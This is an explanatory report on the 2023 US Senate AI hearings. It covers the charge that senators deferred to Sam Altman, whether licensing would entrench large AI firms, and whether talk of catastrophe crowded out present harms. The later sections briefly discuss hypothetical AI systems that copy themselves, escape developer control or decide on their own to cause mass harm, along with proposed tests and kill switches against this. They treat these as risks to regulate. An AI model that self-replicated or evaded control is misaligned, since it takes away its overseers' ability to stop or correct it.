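# Reactions to the 2023 Senate Judiciary AI hearings and the charge of regulatory capture

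## What happened at the 2023 hearings, and were senators too friendly to OpenAI?

Between May and September 2023, the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held three hearings on how to regulate artificial intelligence. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

The release of ChatGPT and regret over social media prompted the hearings. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request, less than six months before the first hearing. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which broadly protected online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. By 2023, senators of both parties thought they had let the platforms grow for decades without holding them responsible for the damage.

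The first hearing, on 16 May, lasted almost three hours. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal opened it by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims. At the second hearing, on 25 July, the senators heard from two computer scientists, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, and from Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press). The third hearing was on 12 September, a day before Senator Chuck Schumer opened his closed forums on AI. Its witnesses were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William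 Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press). Of the nine witnesses, five worked for companies and four were academics.

Critics of the hearings mostly spoke of regulatory capture, the process in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. It has two forms. In capture by entry barrier, only established companies can afford to follow the rules. In capture by weak rules, an industry has no rules, or rules too weak to constrain it. Marcus warned the senators about both in one answer on 16 May. Much of the suspicion was about the licensing system Altman proposed that day, under which a company would need government permission before it built or released AI models above a certain threshold of capability. But capture can start well before anyone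 drafts a rule, through whom lawmakers listen to and how hard they push, which is why the senators' manner that morning drew so much comment.

### The welcome and its defenders

Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called the hearing historic and said he could not recall large companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". Cory Booker of New Jersey called it one of the best hearings he had attended in that Congress. Peter Welch of Vermont said that senators have short attention spans but that he had sat through all of it and enjoyed every minute. None of the three belonged to the subcommittee; they took part as members of the full committee. Even Marcus, who had come to warn the senators, told them that seeing both parties discuss the matter together gave him some hope.

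Some of the think-tank response was warm too. Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023) described the bipartisan calls for tougher rules as surprising when most conversations in Washington were polarised. Several researchers at the Center for a New American Security gave their reactions in CNAS (2023). Michael Depp thought it "heartening" that senators were engaging with the technology itself. He pointed to Chris Coons of Delaware, who had asked Altman about constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles instead of relying on people to label harmful output. Depp also expected the goodwill to fade once senators began working out the details of a licence or an agency.

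His colleague Caleb Withers advised anyone who distrusted Altman to call his bluff by writing the rules he had asked for. Those rules would cover the most advanced models, and Withers argued that at present they would burden only a handful of very rich laboratories. This is a better defence of the hearing than the talk of history, because it does not depend on Altman's sincerity.

Durbin's account of the history was shaky. TIME pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had told Congress in 2020 that he wanted a more active role for governments and regulators, and had brought a list of suggestions. Technology executives had been pleading for regulation for years, but senators now responded differently.

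### The charge of deference

TIME suspected that the senators were making up for their failure on social media by being "too credulous" about how technologists wanted their own tools regulated. In *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*, CNN's Brian Fung (2023) wrote that Altman had "charmed the socks off Congress" and might have won a privileged role in writing the rules. He noticed that Booker kept calling Altman "Sam" while using surnames for the other two witnesses, which the official record confirms. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* judged that Altman had succeeded, since lawmakers had treated him as the responsible steward of a technology that was coming anyway. Axios agreed that lawmakers had welcomed him but expected their goodwill to end as soon as AI eliminated jobs in their districts.

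The sharpest of these pieces was by the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson (2023), in *Comment*. She called the testimony "a master class in wooing policymakers" and argued that Altman risked very little by agreeing with the senators. Congress had a dismal record on technology law, with no federal privacy statute after years of bipartisan complaint, so a chief executive could endorse every worry the senators raised and expect nothing to come of it. Most of the coverage focused on the danger that Altman would write the rules, but Olson worried that there would be no rules and that the senators' enthusiasm would help people believe some were coming.

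Nearly every account included an exchange in which John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. He interrupted Montgomery repeatedly for being vague and told Marcus he was not sure he agreed with a safety review before release. Altman gave a numbered list of a licensing agency, safety standards with specific tests, and independent audits. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer those rules, and the room laughed when Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy asked whether anyone else would be qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations.

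Olson slightly exaggerated the exchange by writing that Altman declined an offer to become the country's top AI regulator. Kennedy had asked a question about qualifications, quite possibly in jest. The end of the exchange deserves more attention, because Altman volunteered to recommend people to regulate his own company, and Kennedy went on to ask Altman about his pay. Marcus objected only afterwards, telling TIME, "We can't really have the companies recommending the regulators".

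On the evening of 15 May, Altman spoke at a dinner for about 60 members of the House of Representatives from both parties. Axios reported that they questioned him for more than two hours, and that Anna Eshoo, who co-chaired the AI Caucus, found him forthcoming and not at all menacing. He also demonstrated ChatGPT, and one guest told Fung that the members were "riveted". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was appalled that someone who stood to be regulated could put on "a magic show" for the regulators on the eve of a hearing. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, republished remarks in which its managing director, Sarah Myers West, took the "chummy" hearing as a sign of how well intimate events like the dinner had worked.

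The dinner does little to explain the hearing on 16 May, because its guests were House members and the questioners were senators. Quartz was right to say that nobody could tell whether it had helped. West's wider point about private access holds up better, because the senators mentioned other meetings. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting privately, and later told Altman that, "having talked to you privately", he agreed that Altman cared deeply about the dangers. Booker recalled finding in his conversations with Altman values that he shared. That same spring Mark Warner of Virginia, who was not on the Judiciary Committee, gave a dinner for Altman and more than a dozen other senators, according to an archived press report, News Sniffer's *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*. Senators routinely meet witnesses before hearings, and IBM had its meetings too,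 but senators less often cite those meetings in open session to vouch for a witness's character.

### What the senators asked

The questioning as a whole was tougher than the press made it sound. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks and received a version of "Simple Man". She asked Altman how OpenAI would pay the artist, and whether he favoured something like SoundExchange, which collects royalties for digital plays of recordings. He had not heard of it. She also asked him to commit to not training models on artists' copyrighted work, voices or likenesses without their consent. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked ChatGPT about a polling place in her state and received an invented address to send voters to. She then pressed Altman on paying local newspapers for their reporting.

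Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether a person harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company. Altman said that was beyond his legal expertise. Graham then asked whether anyone had ever sued OpenAI, and for what. Jon Ossoff of Georgia twice pressed Altman to answer. When Altman offered to follow up later on which capabilities should trigger a licence, Ossoff told him to give his opinion anyway, and Altman named the power to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents. When Altman said he lacked expertise on privacy law, Ossoff said he would still like to hear his view. Ossoff ended by telling Altman to get far ahead on children's safety, or he, Blumenthal and Hawley would "look very harshly" on what OpenAI deployed.

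Hawley distrusted the day's central proposal. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, and proposed a private right of action, which would let harmed individuals take a company to court themselves. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people could already sue.

The senators asked hard questions but were much worse at noticing when they had not received an answer. When Blackburn asked Altman for a commitment, he explained that Jukebox, OpenAI's music generator, was a research release and not a product. She moved on to the old file-sharing service Napster, and he never gave the commitment. When Ossoff warned about children, Altman replied "We couldn't agree more" and added that OpenAI did not design its systems to hold people's attention. The seven-minute rounds explain some of this, but not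 why Marcus had to point out that Altman had dodged Blumenthal's question about his worst fear. Blumenthal, the chairman, had already gone on to the next witness. Altman said that his industry might do significant harm to the world only after Marcus pointed out the omission.

A clearer omission was the senators' failure to press Altman on training data. Marcus told them that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data had gone into GPT-4, the company's newest model, though he supposed Altman did. Altman was sitting beside him, under oath, but no senator asked him at any point in the session to say what the data was or to promise to disclose it. Ossoff came nearest when he asked about text taken from the open web. He learned that the right to opt out that Altman had just endorsed covered only what users typed into OpenAI's own products. Olson had singled out training data as the thing real regulation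 would force the company to reveal. Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion*, a newsletter analysis of the hearing, noted that the foreign workers who label data for OpenAI were not discussed either. It also said, wrongly, that the environmental impact of training never came up. Marcus mentioned it, but no senator pursued the point.

IBM's witness, Montgomery, got the roughest treatment of the morning. When she told Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency for AI, he cut her off several times, saying he could not understand how anyone could hold that view about such a transformative technology. Several senators had arrived wanting a regulator, and Altman, the most famous witness, urged them to create one. He was told he was "on the right track". This suggests that senators were friendly to Altman more because he agreed with them than because they favored OpenAI or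 companies in general.

The sources differ slightly on how warmly the chairman, Blumenthal, praised Altman. Fung quoted him as worrying that rules might shut out "responsible good guys such as our representative in this industry right now", which sounds like praise for Altman. The printed record has "such as are represented in this industry right now", which could refer to anyone in the industry. But near the end Blumenthal did say that he sensed in the witnesses a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part. He had just complained that industries always favour rules in general but oppose every specific rule, so he knew the pattern and had decided that this case was different. Earlier he had also warned that a new agency would be helpless without money and scientific expertise, and that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" it.

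Hawley's tone hardened over the series of hearings. Soon after the first, he cautioned against being "too laudatory" of OpenAI, according to a report archived by News Sniffer. In July he said he had no interest at all in the companies' profitability, and that it would be a nightmare if two or three corporations that behaved like governments controlled the AI industry. In September he called Smith and Dally "corporatists". Blumenthal stayed friendlier, and said at the September hearing that he had found a "hunger for rules" among industry leaders such as Smith.

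### Politeness and arm's length

Despite its doubts, TIME did not think a rougher hearing would have been better. When Zuckerberg, Jack Dorsey of Twitter and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok testified, senators often used the hearings to record sound bites attacking them, and the public learned little about policy. Marcus gave the magazine a more useful standard than friendliness or hostility when he said that governments and companies need not be adversaries, "but it has to be at arm's length".

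Fung attributed the senators' warmth mainly to OpenAI's call for regulation. Graham's treatment of Montgomery fits that explanation, but a later hearing complicates it. When Altman next testified, before the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, he warned instead against rules that would slow American AI down. (By July 2026 he had changed position again, and Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he backed legislation to slow development.) Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers at the 2025 hearing were again "largely friendly and deferential". The comparison is loose because that was a different committee and its subject was the race with China, but it suggests that Altman could expect a kind reception whether he asked for regulation or argued against it.

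Marcus's standard is easiest to apply to Kennedy's question about Altman's pay. After the exchange about who should run the agency, Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said no, he was paid enough for health insurance, and "I have no equity in OpenAI". Kennedy said that was interesting and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman said he did the work because he loved it. Nobody returned to the subject, although the answer did a lot to make him look like someone with no stake in the outcome.

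Altman's answer under oath was incomplete because it left out an indirect financial interest in OpenAI. Before he ran OpenAI full time, he had been president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups and had put money into OpenAI. Blumenthal mentioned the Y Combinator job when introducing him. Five weeks after the hearing, Altman told a technology conference that he still stood to gain an "immaterial" amount through Y Combinator's investment, according to Fortune (2023), so he was not keeping the interest secret.

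The matter came up in court in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. Altman confirmed in testimony that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023. Altman's lawyers accused Molo of parading unsubstantiated allegations, Tech Brew reported. Altman may also have had a second indirect holding. All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia* reports that he told an interviewer he once owned a little of OpenAI through a fund run by the investment firm Sequoia and had since sold it, but the outlet is minor and the claim is weaker than the court testimony.

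"No equity" was therefore accurate about shares in Altman's own name but wrong as a description of his whole interest. By his own account the Y Combinator share is small, and that share alone seems weak grounds for accusing him of misleading the Senate. But Molo also showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman held stakes. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) put the combined value of those stakes at more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, including $1.7 billion in one fusion power company, Helion Energy. Those figures don't establish what he owned in May 2023 or what it was worth then, but they do show that someone with no OpenAI shares can still gain a great deal from the deals OpenAI makes. One more question from Kennedy might have brought this out. The House Oversight Committee (2026)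 later wrote to Altman about his conflicts of interest, on 8 May 2026.

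## Would licensing have protected the leading AI companies?

Whether licensing would have kept newcomers out depends on who would have needed a licence and what it would have cost them. The people who favoured licensing in 2023 disagreed about both.

### The proposals

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman added detail to his three-part plan as senators pressed him. The licensing agency could grant and revoke licences. One of the safety tests before release would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. The auditors would be experts from outside both the company and the agency.

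Altman told Senator Ossoff that the easier way to set the licensing threshold was by the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He preferred a list of dangerous capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers below the threshold could continue under "a different framework". Altman said a computing threshold would have to change and might fall as algorithms became more efficient. A falling threshold would gradually require licences from smaller developers he had meant to exempt.

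Marcus wanted a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out before a medicine goes on sale. A developer would have to argue that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge the argument. An agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. Marcus worried most about companies releasing systems to 100 million people without external review, but could accept unreviewed releases to one million or ten million. A start-up with a powerful model and few users might therefore need Altman's licence but not Marcus's review.

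IBM's Montgomery wanted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. While resisting Graham on a new agency, she allowed that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Her opposition softened later in the morning, when Booker asked whether she could envision a need for a nimble agency to monitor AI and she said "Oh, absolutely."

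*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023, archived by AGORA), the outline for an AI law that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published the week before the September hearing, covered more companies than Altman's plan. Developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, expressly to limit capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and industry. They also included the private right of action that Hawley had proposed in May.

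The senators' outline set no threshold for computing power and did not exempt small companies. It would have required a ten-person start-up making facial recognition software to register, just like OpenAI. A bill might have fixed this, but the outline as written was harder on small firms than the plan Altman had described to Ossoff.

Microsoft's Brad Smith supported the framework on 12 September. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-154*, he called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not sufficient, and compared it to a driving licence. He did not want a single agency to handle everything. The FDA, for example, would still approve drugs and would have to learn to assess AI for itself.

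Smith (2023) went further in his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, and proposed licensing the data centres on which AI runs. Developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed cloud infrastructure. His stated reason was security, since an attacker who breaks into the cloud can corrupt the model. But Microsoft is one of the world's largest sellers of cloud computing, and this rule would send AI developers to companies like it. The proposal is therefore more open to the charge of self-interest than Altman's answer to Kennedy.

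### The warnings in the hearing room

Witnesses and senators themselves raised most of the objections to licensing. Near the end of the May hearing, Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said it might slow American industry enough for China to get ahead. He then warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't", and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

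Marcus answered next and called the danger regulatory capture. He worried about rules that worked like greenwashing, so that "nothing really happens", and that kept out small companies with "so much burden that only the big players can do it". He added that he fully agreed with what Altman had said. Altman had described the entry barrier and asked the senators to avoid it before Marcus named it. This counts only a little in Altman's favour, because a company that wanted a barrier would also have promised to spare its small rivals.

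When Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman said he expected only a small number of companies to build leading-edge models, because of the resources required. He saw dangers in that but also a benefit, since the government would have fewer companies to keep "a careful eye on". He may be right that fewer companies would be easier to supervise, but that gives a regulator a reason not to want more of them. Blumenthal seemed aware of this problem when he said that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger".

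Hawley distrusted agencies and preferred to let people sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether that was slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it was. Marcus also doubted that existing law could deal with someone who produced billions of pieces of misinformation, because courts are used to judging one piece at a time. Hawley argued that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself, and he asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

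A private right of action lets injured people sue without an official's permission, so a captured agency can't stop them. But liability can also favour incumbents, the companies already established in a market, because a large company can pay its lawyers for ten years and a start-up usually can't.

### How a licence becomes a barrier

Hawley's suspicion of agencies has a long history in economics. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces it to George Stigler, who formalised the theory of capture and held that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry". Citing Thomas Metcalf's article "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025), it adds that AI is especially exposed to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Critics were already applying this reasoning to AI companies in 2023. *Views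 on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a survey of positions in the AI debate, records the claim that warnings about human extinction encourage red tape that "locks in the advantages of large corporations".

Suppose a licence cost every applicant $10 million a year in testing, audits and legal work. A firm with annual revenue of $10 million would have to spend all of it on the licence, while a firm with revenue of $1 billion would spend 1%. The large firm might welcome the rule if losing its small competitors were worth more to it than that 1%.

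Now suppose that a threshold exempts the small firm. It pays nothing while the large firm still pays its 1%, so the rule slightly favours the newcomer. But if the newcomer grows and crosses the threshold with revenues of $50 million, it has to spend a fifth of them on compliance, and it may prefer to stay small or sell itself to an incumbent. Altman's threshold depended on computing power or capability, so a start-up with rich investors could also cross it before earning anything. Such a start-up would already be spending heavily, though, and a $10 million licence would add only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

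Altman's version of licensing looks like a weak barrier at the top of the market, because the cost of computing already kept almost everyone out. The framework's licence for high-risk uses could be a stronger barrier. A small company can build a facial recognition system for far less than a billion dollars, and the cost of a licence could put it out of business.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, face another obstacle besides money. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but a developer who has published the model's parameters can do neither. The recall power Marcus proposed would have been very hard to apply to such a model, and a licence that required monitoring might have ruled out open release. Altman told the senators he did not want to slow open-source work, but he also said its developers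 would still have to "comply with things", and nobody asked him to specify the requirements.

Others doubted that licensing could work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that it was not feasible, because the cost of building capable models keeps falling and more people can build them. At the September hearing, according to Miller's transcript, William Dally of NVIDIA similarly said that AI algorithms are already widely published and that no company or nation controls "a choke point to AI development". He accepted stricter licensing for high-risk sectors but did not want AI concentrated in a few powerful firms. NVIDIA sells chips to AI developers, so it benefits when there are many of them.

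The argument that licensing is unworkable is hard to reconcile with the argument that it would create a monopoly. If nobody can enforce licences, they won't protect incumbents for long. Both arguments can be true only if licences bind law-abiding American start-ups while foreign and careless developers ignore them. That might benefit the incumbents, but it would be bad for everyone else.

Hartzog, the law professor at the September hearing, worried that the rules would be too easy for companies to follow. He called audits, assessments and certifications necessary but only half measures, because industry turns them into "managerial box-checking exercises". Many of the framework's licence requirements were of this kind. If a company could get a licence without changing its business, that would be capture through weak rules. Hartzog wanted lawmakers to ask whether some systems should exist at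 all, and to ban emotion recognition and predictive policing.

### Replies to the charge

Caleb Withers advised calling Altman's bluff because a rule can be good even if the person who suggests it has bad motives. Altman was also not the only person to suggest a new regulator. Welch told the May hearing that he had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before, while in the House. In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new organisation "to license AI software".

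Some supporters of licensing conceded part of the charge. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which considered licences for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, acknowledged that licensing might centralise power. That is a drawback to weigh against any safety the licences bring. Requiring licences only for models above a threshold reduces this drawback but does not remove it.

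*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes central regulation, also doubts part of the argument about entry barriers. It says that in recent decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that shut out competitors, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. Its greater concern is the industries AI threatens. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would all have reasons to press a central regulator to hold AI back, a form of capture few people mentioned in 2023.

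Accusations of capture are also useful to companies that want no rules. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues questioned the sincerity of corporate accusations of capture that seemed to serve the accuser's own interests. Their examples included the May hearing itself and statements by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. The accusation may still be true, but an investor in AI start-ups who complains about licensing has as much at stake as Altman did when he asked for it.

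### What researchers found

For the same study, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists in January and February 2024. They spoke to a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They asked what the public needed from regulation and what the companies wanted, then showed each person a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

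Most interviewees feared that industry would bring about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two were sceptical. One, from a think tank, said that AI developers were not yet seeking protection from competition because their products were not yet profitable. Another, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry did not apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The third, the former staffer, suspected that large companies might want the law to require what they already did, so that they would spend nothing more while their competitors had to catch up. Altman's plan would fit that description fairly well, since he told Hawley that he wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had developed for GPT-4.

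Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only when it produces a policy that harms the public, and most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured in this sense. The sample was small, and the interviewees were giving opinions about companies' aims, which the companies had good reason to hide. Still, the people closest to the policy process worried much less about entry barriers than the public argument over Altman suggests.

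Two details from the interviews complicate the usual division of the May witnesses into supporters and opponents of regulation. Interviewees reported that companies had pushed for the position IBM took, which was to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose systems. One also described companies trying to weaken the European Union's AI Act by raising its computing threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. Senators could use a high threshold and an open-source exemption to protect small developers, but a high threshold also exempts more of the large companies' models. A lawmaker trying to prevent rules that shut out competitors can therefore end up helping large companies weaken the rules, which is another form of capture.

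In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to ignoring existing law, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Both are arguments for fewer rules, so the study supports the same conclusion as the interviews.

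The study by Birhane and colleagues can't show how common capture is, and they do not claim that it does. Researchers had collected 25 of the 100 articles specifically because those articles were about capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of them but in only 3% of the other 75, which came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Two people read each article independently, and for 35 articles they had no mechanism in common until they discussed the article. The Reuters articles also begin in October 2023, after all three hearings, and do not directly address the senators' licensing plan.

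### Altman's change of position

In May 2023 Altman's first recommendation to Senator Kennedy was a licensing agency. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that he opposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. OpenAI had grown much larger in between, so if he had wanted licences to keep competitors out, he would have had more to protect in 2025. His reversal therefore fits regulatory capture through weak rules better than capture through barriers to entry.

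Altman's 2025 testimony does not settle what he wanted in 2023. He may have believed in licensing and changed his mind as foreign competition grew. The worry about China that he pressed in 2025 was not new, since it was the first danger he had mentioned to Welch. But he may instead have supported a rule he never expected Congress to pass, as Olson suspected, and dropped it once supporting it no longer helped him.

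His turn back towards regulation in 2026 makes it even harder to infer a fixed strategy from any one appearance. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

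## Did talk of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Some critics cared less about who would profit from licences than about which dangers the licences were meant to address. They thought the hearings dwelt on catastrophic risk, such as AI causing mass casualties or escaping human control, and left too little time for present harms such as discrimination, fraud, privacy loss and false information.

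### The distraction argument

Congress can deal with only a few subjects at once. The argument is that a warning about human extinction is more gripping than one about a biased hiring program, so it takes up the hearings, the headlines and the experts' time. Lawmakers then write rules for powerful systems that nobody has built yet, while companies go on selling the ones they have. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because a chief executive may sincerely fear a future model and still benefit from a law that applies only to that model.

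Will Oremus, a technology reporter at The Washington Post, said in a radio interview the week of the May hearing, On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, that the hearing "really focused more on the speculative harms". He distinguished "AI safety", which concerns how to stop a very intelligent system going rogue, from "AI ethics", which concerns how people misuse today's tools or trust them too much. He worried that companies would hand decisions to systems not good enough to make them, and that patients would put medical questions to a chatbot without knowing whether it had learned from doctors or quacks. He also pointed out that the senators had not invited the researchers from Google's ethical AI team who had warned early on about bias and energy use in large language models.

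Sarah Myers West said in press remarks republished by the AI Now Institute that Altman's proposals should have included limits on AI in policing and on the use of biometric data. Speaking separately about Schumer's work on AI, she said that "fear-mongering about future AI harms" can distract from what lawmakers could do immediately. She gave local bans on facial recognition as an example of regulation that had worked.

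In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises its two main complaints. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

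### What the senators discussed in May

Oremus's description of the May hearing does not fit the transcript well. Thirteen senators asked questions in the first round. Their main subjects, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, were as follows.

| Senator | Main subjects in the first round |
|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Labels showing how accurate a model is; jobs |
| Hawley | Manipulation of voters; the fight for people's attention |
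| Durbin | Lessons of Section 230; which agency could act |
| Blackburn | Musicians' copyright; privacy |
| Klobuchar | False election information; local news |
| Graham | Liability; a licensing agency |
| Coons | Deciding when a model is safe to release; democratic values |
| Kennedy | Which reforms to adopt |
| Hirono | Harmful content; how a licence would work |
| Padilla | Languages other than English; bias |
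| Ossoff | What a law should cover; police use; privacy; children |
| Booker | A new agency; corporate concentration |
| Welch | The dangers of creating an agency |

Only Kennedy based his question on the possibility of mass death. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, intentionally or not, "to kill all of us". Blumenthal, the chairman, quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs" and asked him about jobs. Blumenthal would hardly have read the statement that way if he had been preoccupied with extinction.

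In the second round, Hawley read out a list he had been keeping of the risks of generative AI "even in its current form": lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He then asked about an open letter, signed by Marcus, that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. The discussion was mostly about whether a pause was practical, and Booker ended it by saying that nobody was going to pause.

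Two witnesses noted how little catastrophe had come up. Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", though he added that he did not think the technology had reached that point. Altman said near the end that most of the time had gone to current risks. He called that appropriate but wanted the senators to spend time on more capable systems as well.

The critics have a stronger case about Altman's proposals. He told Kennedy that safety standards should focus on the danger in Kennedy's "kill all of us" hypothesis. When Hirono asked how a licence would protect the country from harmful content, he suggested labelling images made by AI. She replied that labels did not require a licensing scheme. Altman agreed and said that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match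 or exceed people at most tasks. So by his own account, the main reform he wanted would have done little about ChatGPT as it then was, which is what the distraction argument predicts.

But he also endorsed other measures that day, including independent audits of accuracy, disclosure when people are dealing with AI, and a right to keep personal data out of training. The senators did not adopt his distinction between existing and future models. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework covered GPT-4 and facial recognition, both of which already existed.

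IBM's Montgomery gave the plainest warning against waiting. When Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, she mentioned the risk of not holding companies accountable for "the harms that they're causing today". She had already told Coons that debate about an agency should not delay rules for "real risks right now", because existing regulators could act. Her point was good, but it also served the interests of IBM, which opposed regulating the technology itself, just as talk of future harms can serve a company's interests.

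West was right that policing and biometrics received little attention. Ossoff asked what should happen if police sought a search warrant because a model had predicted something about a person, and Altman said nobody should face prosecution on the basis of an AI system's output. Neither man proposed a rule on this. Blumenthal brought up facial recognition mainly to praise the government's accuracy test for it, which he thought might be a model for testing chatbots. But talk of extinction cannot have displaced these subjects, because there was so little of it. Elections, copyright and the design of an agency took up far more of the morning.

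### The July hearing

When Altman asked for more time on future systems, Blumenthal answered that the danger might be closer than many people appreciated. He opened the July hearing on that theme. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said the people he met were most gripped by the image of an out-of-control device copying itself and perhaps creating viruses, and that the witnesses' written testimony reinforced such nightmares. He now wanted an agency that would also pay for research on countermeasures.

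Amodei divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones from misuse of models that are good at science, and long-term ones from models that act on their own. He spent his opening statement on the medium-term risks. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to learn whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the steps require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, which protects the public. Models in 2023 could supply some of that knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected a substantial risk that models could supply all of it in two to three years, and he later urged the senators to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

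Bengio was more concerned about losing control of AI systems more capable than people. He and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now thought it might take a few years or a few decades. He calculated that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by perhaps a factor of 100. Because some people would break the rules anyway, he also wanted several countries to jointly run secure laboratories to develop defences.

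Russell said that most of his work in the previous decade had been on how to "maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves". He said engineers did not understand how large language models worked inside or what goals they had absorbed from imitating people. He asked for a kill switch that someone would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself, and for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people.

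Blumenthal took these warnings a little further than the witnesses. He said they all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", not decades. Bengio replied that it could be a few years but "could also be a couple of decades". Blumenthal also imagined an AI that decided by itself to create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply, and said such possibilities made a new agency urgent.

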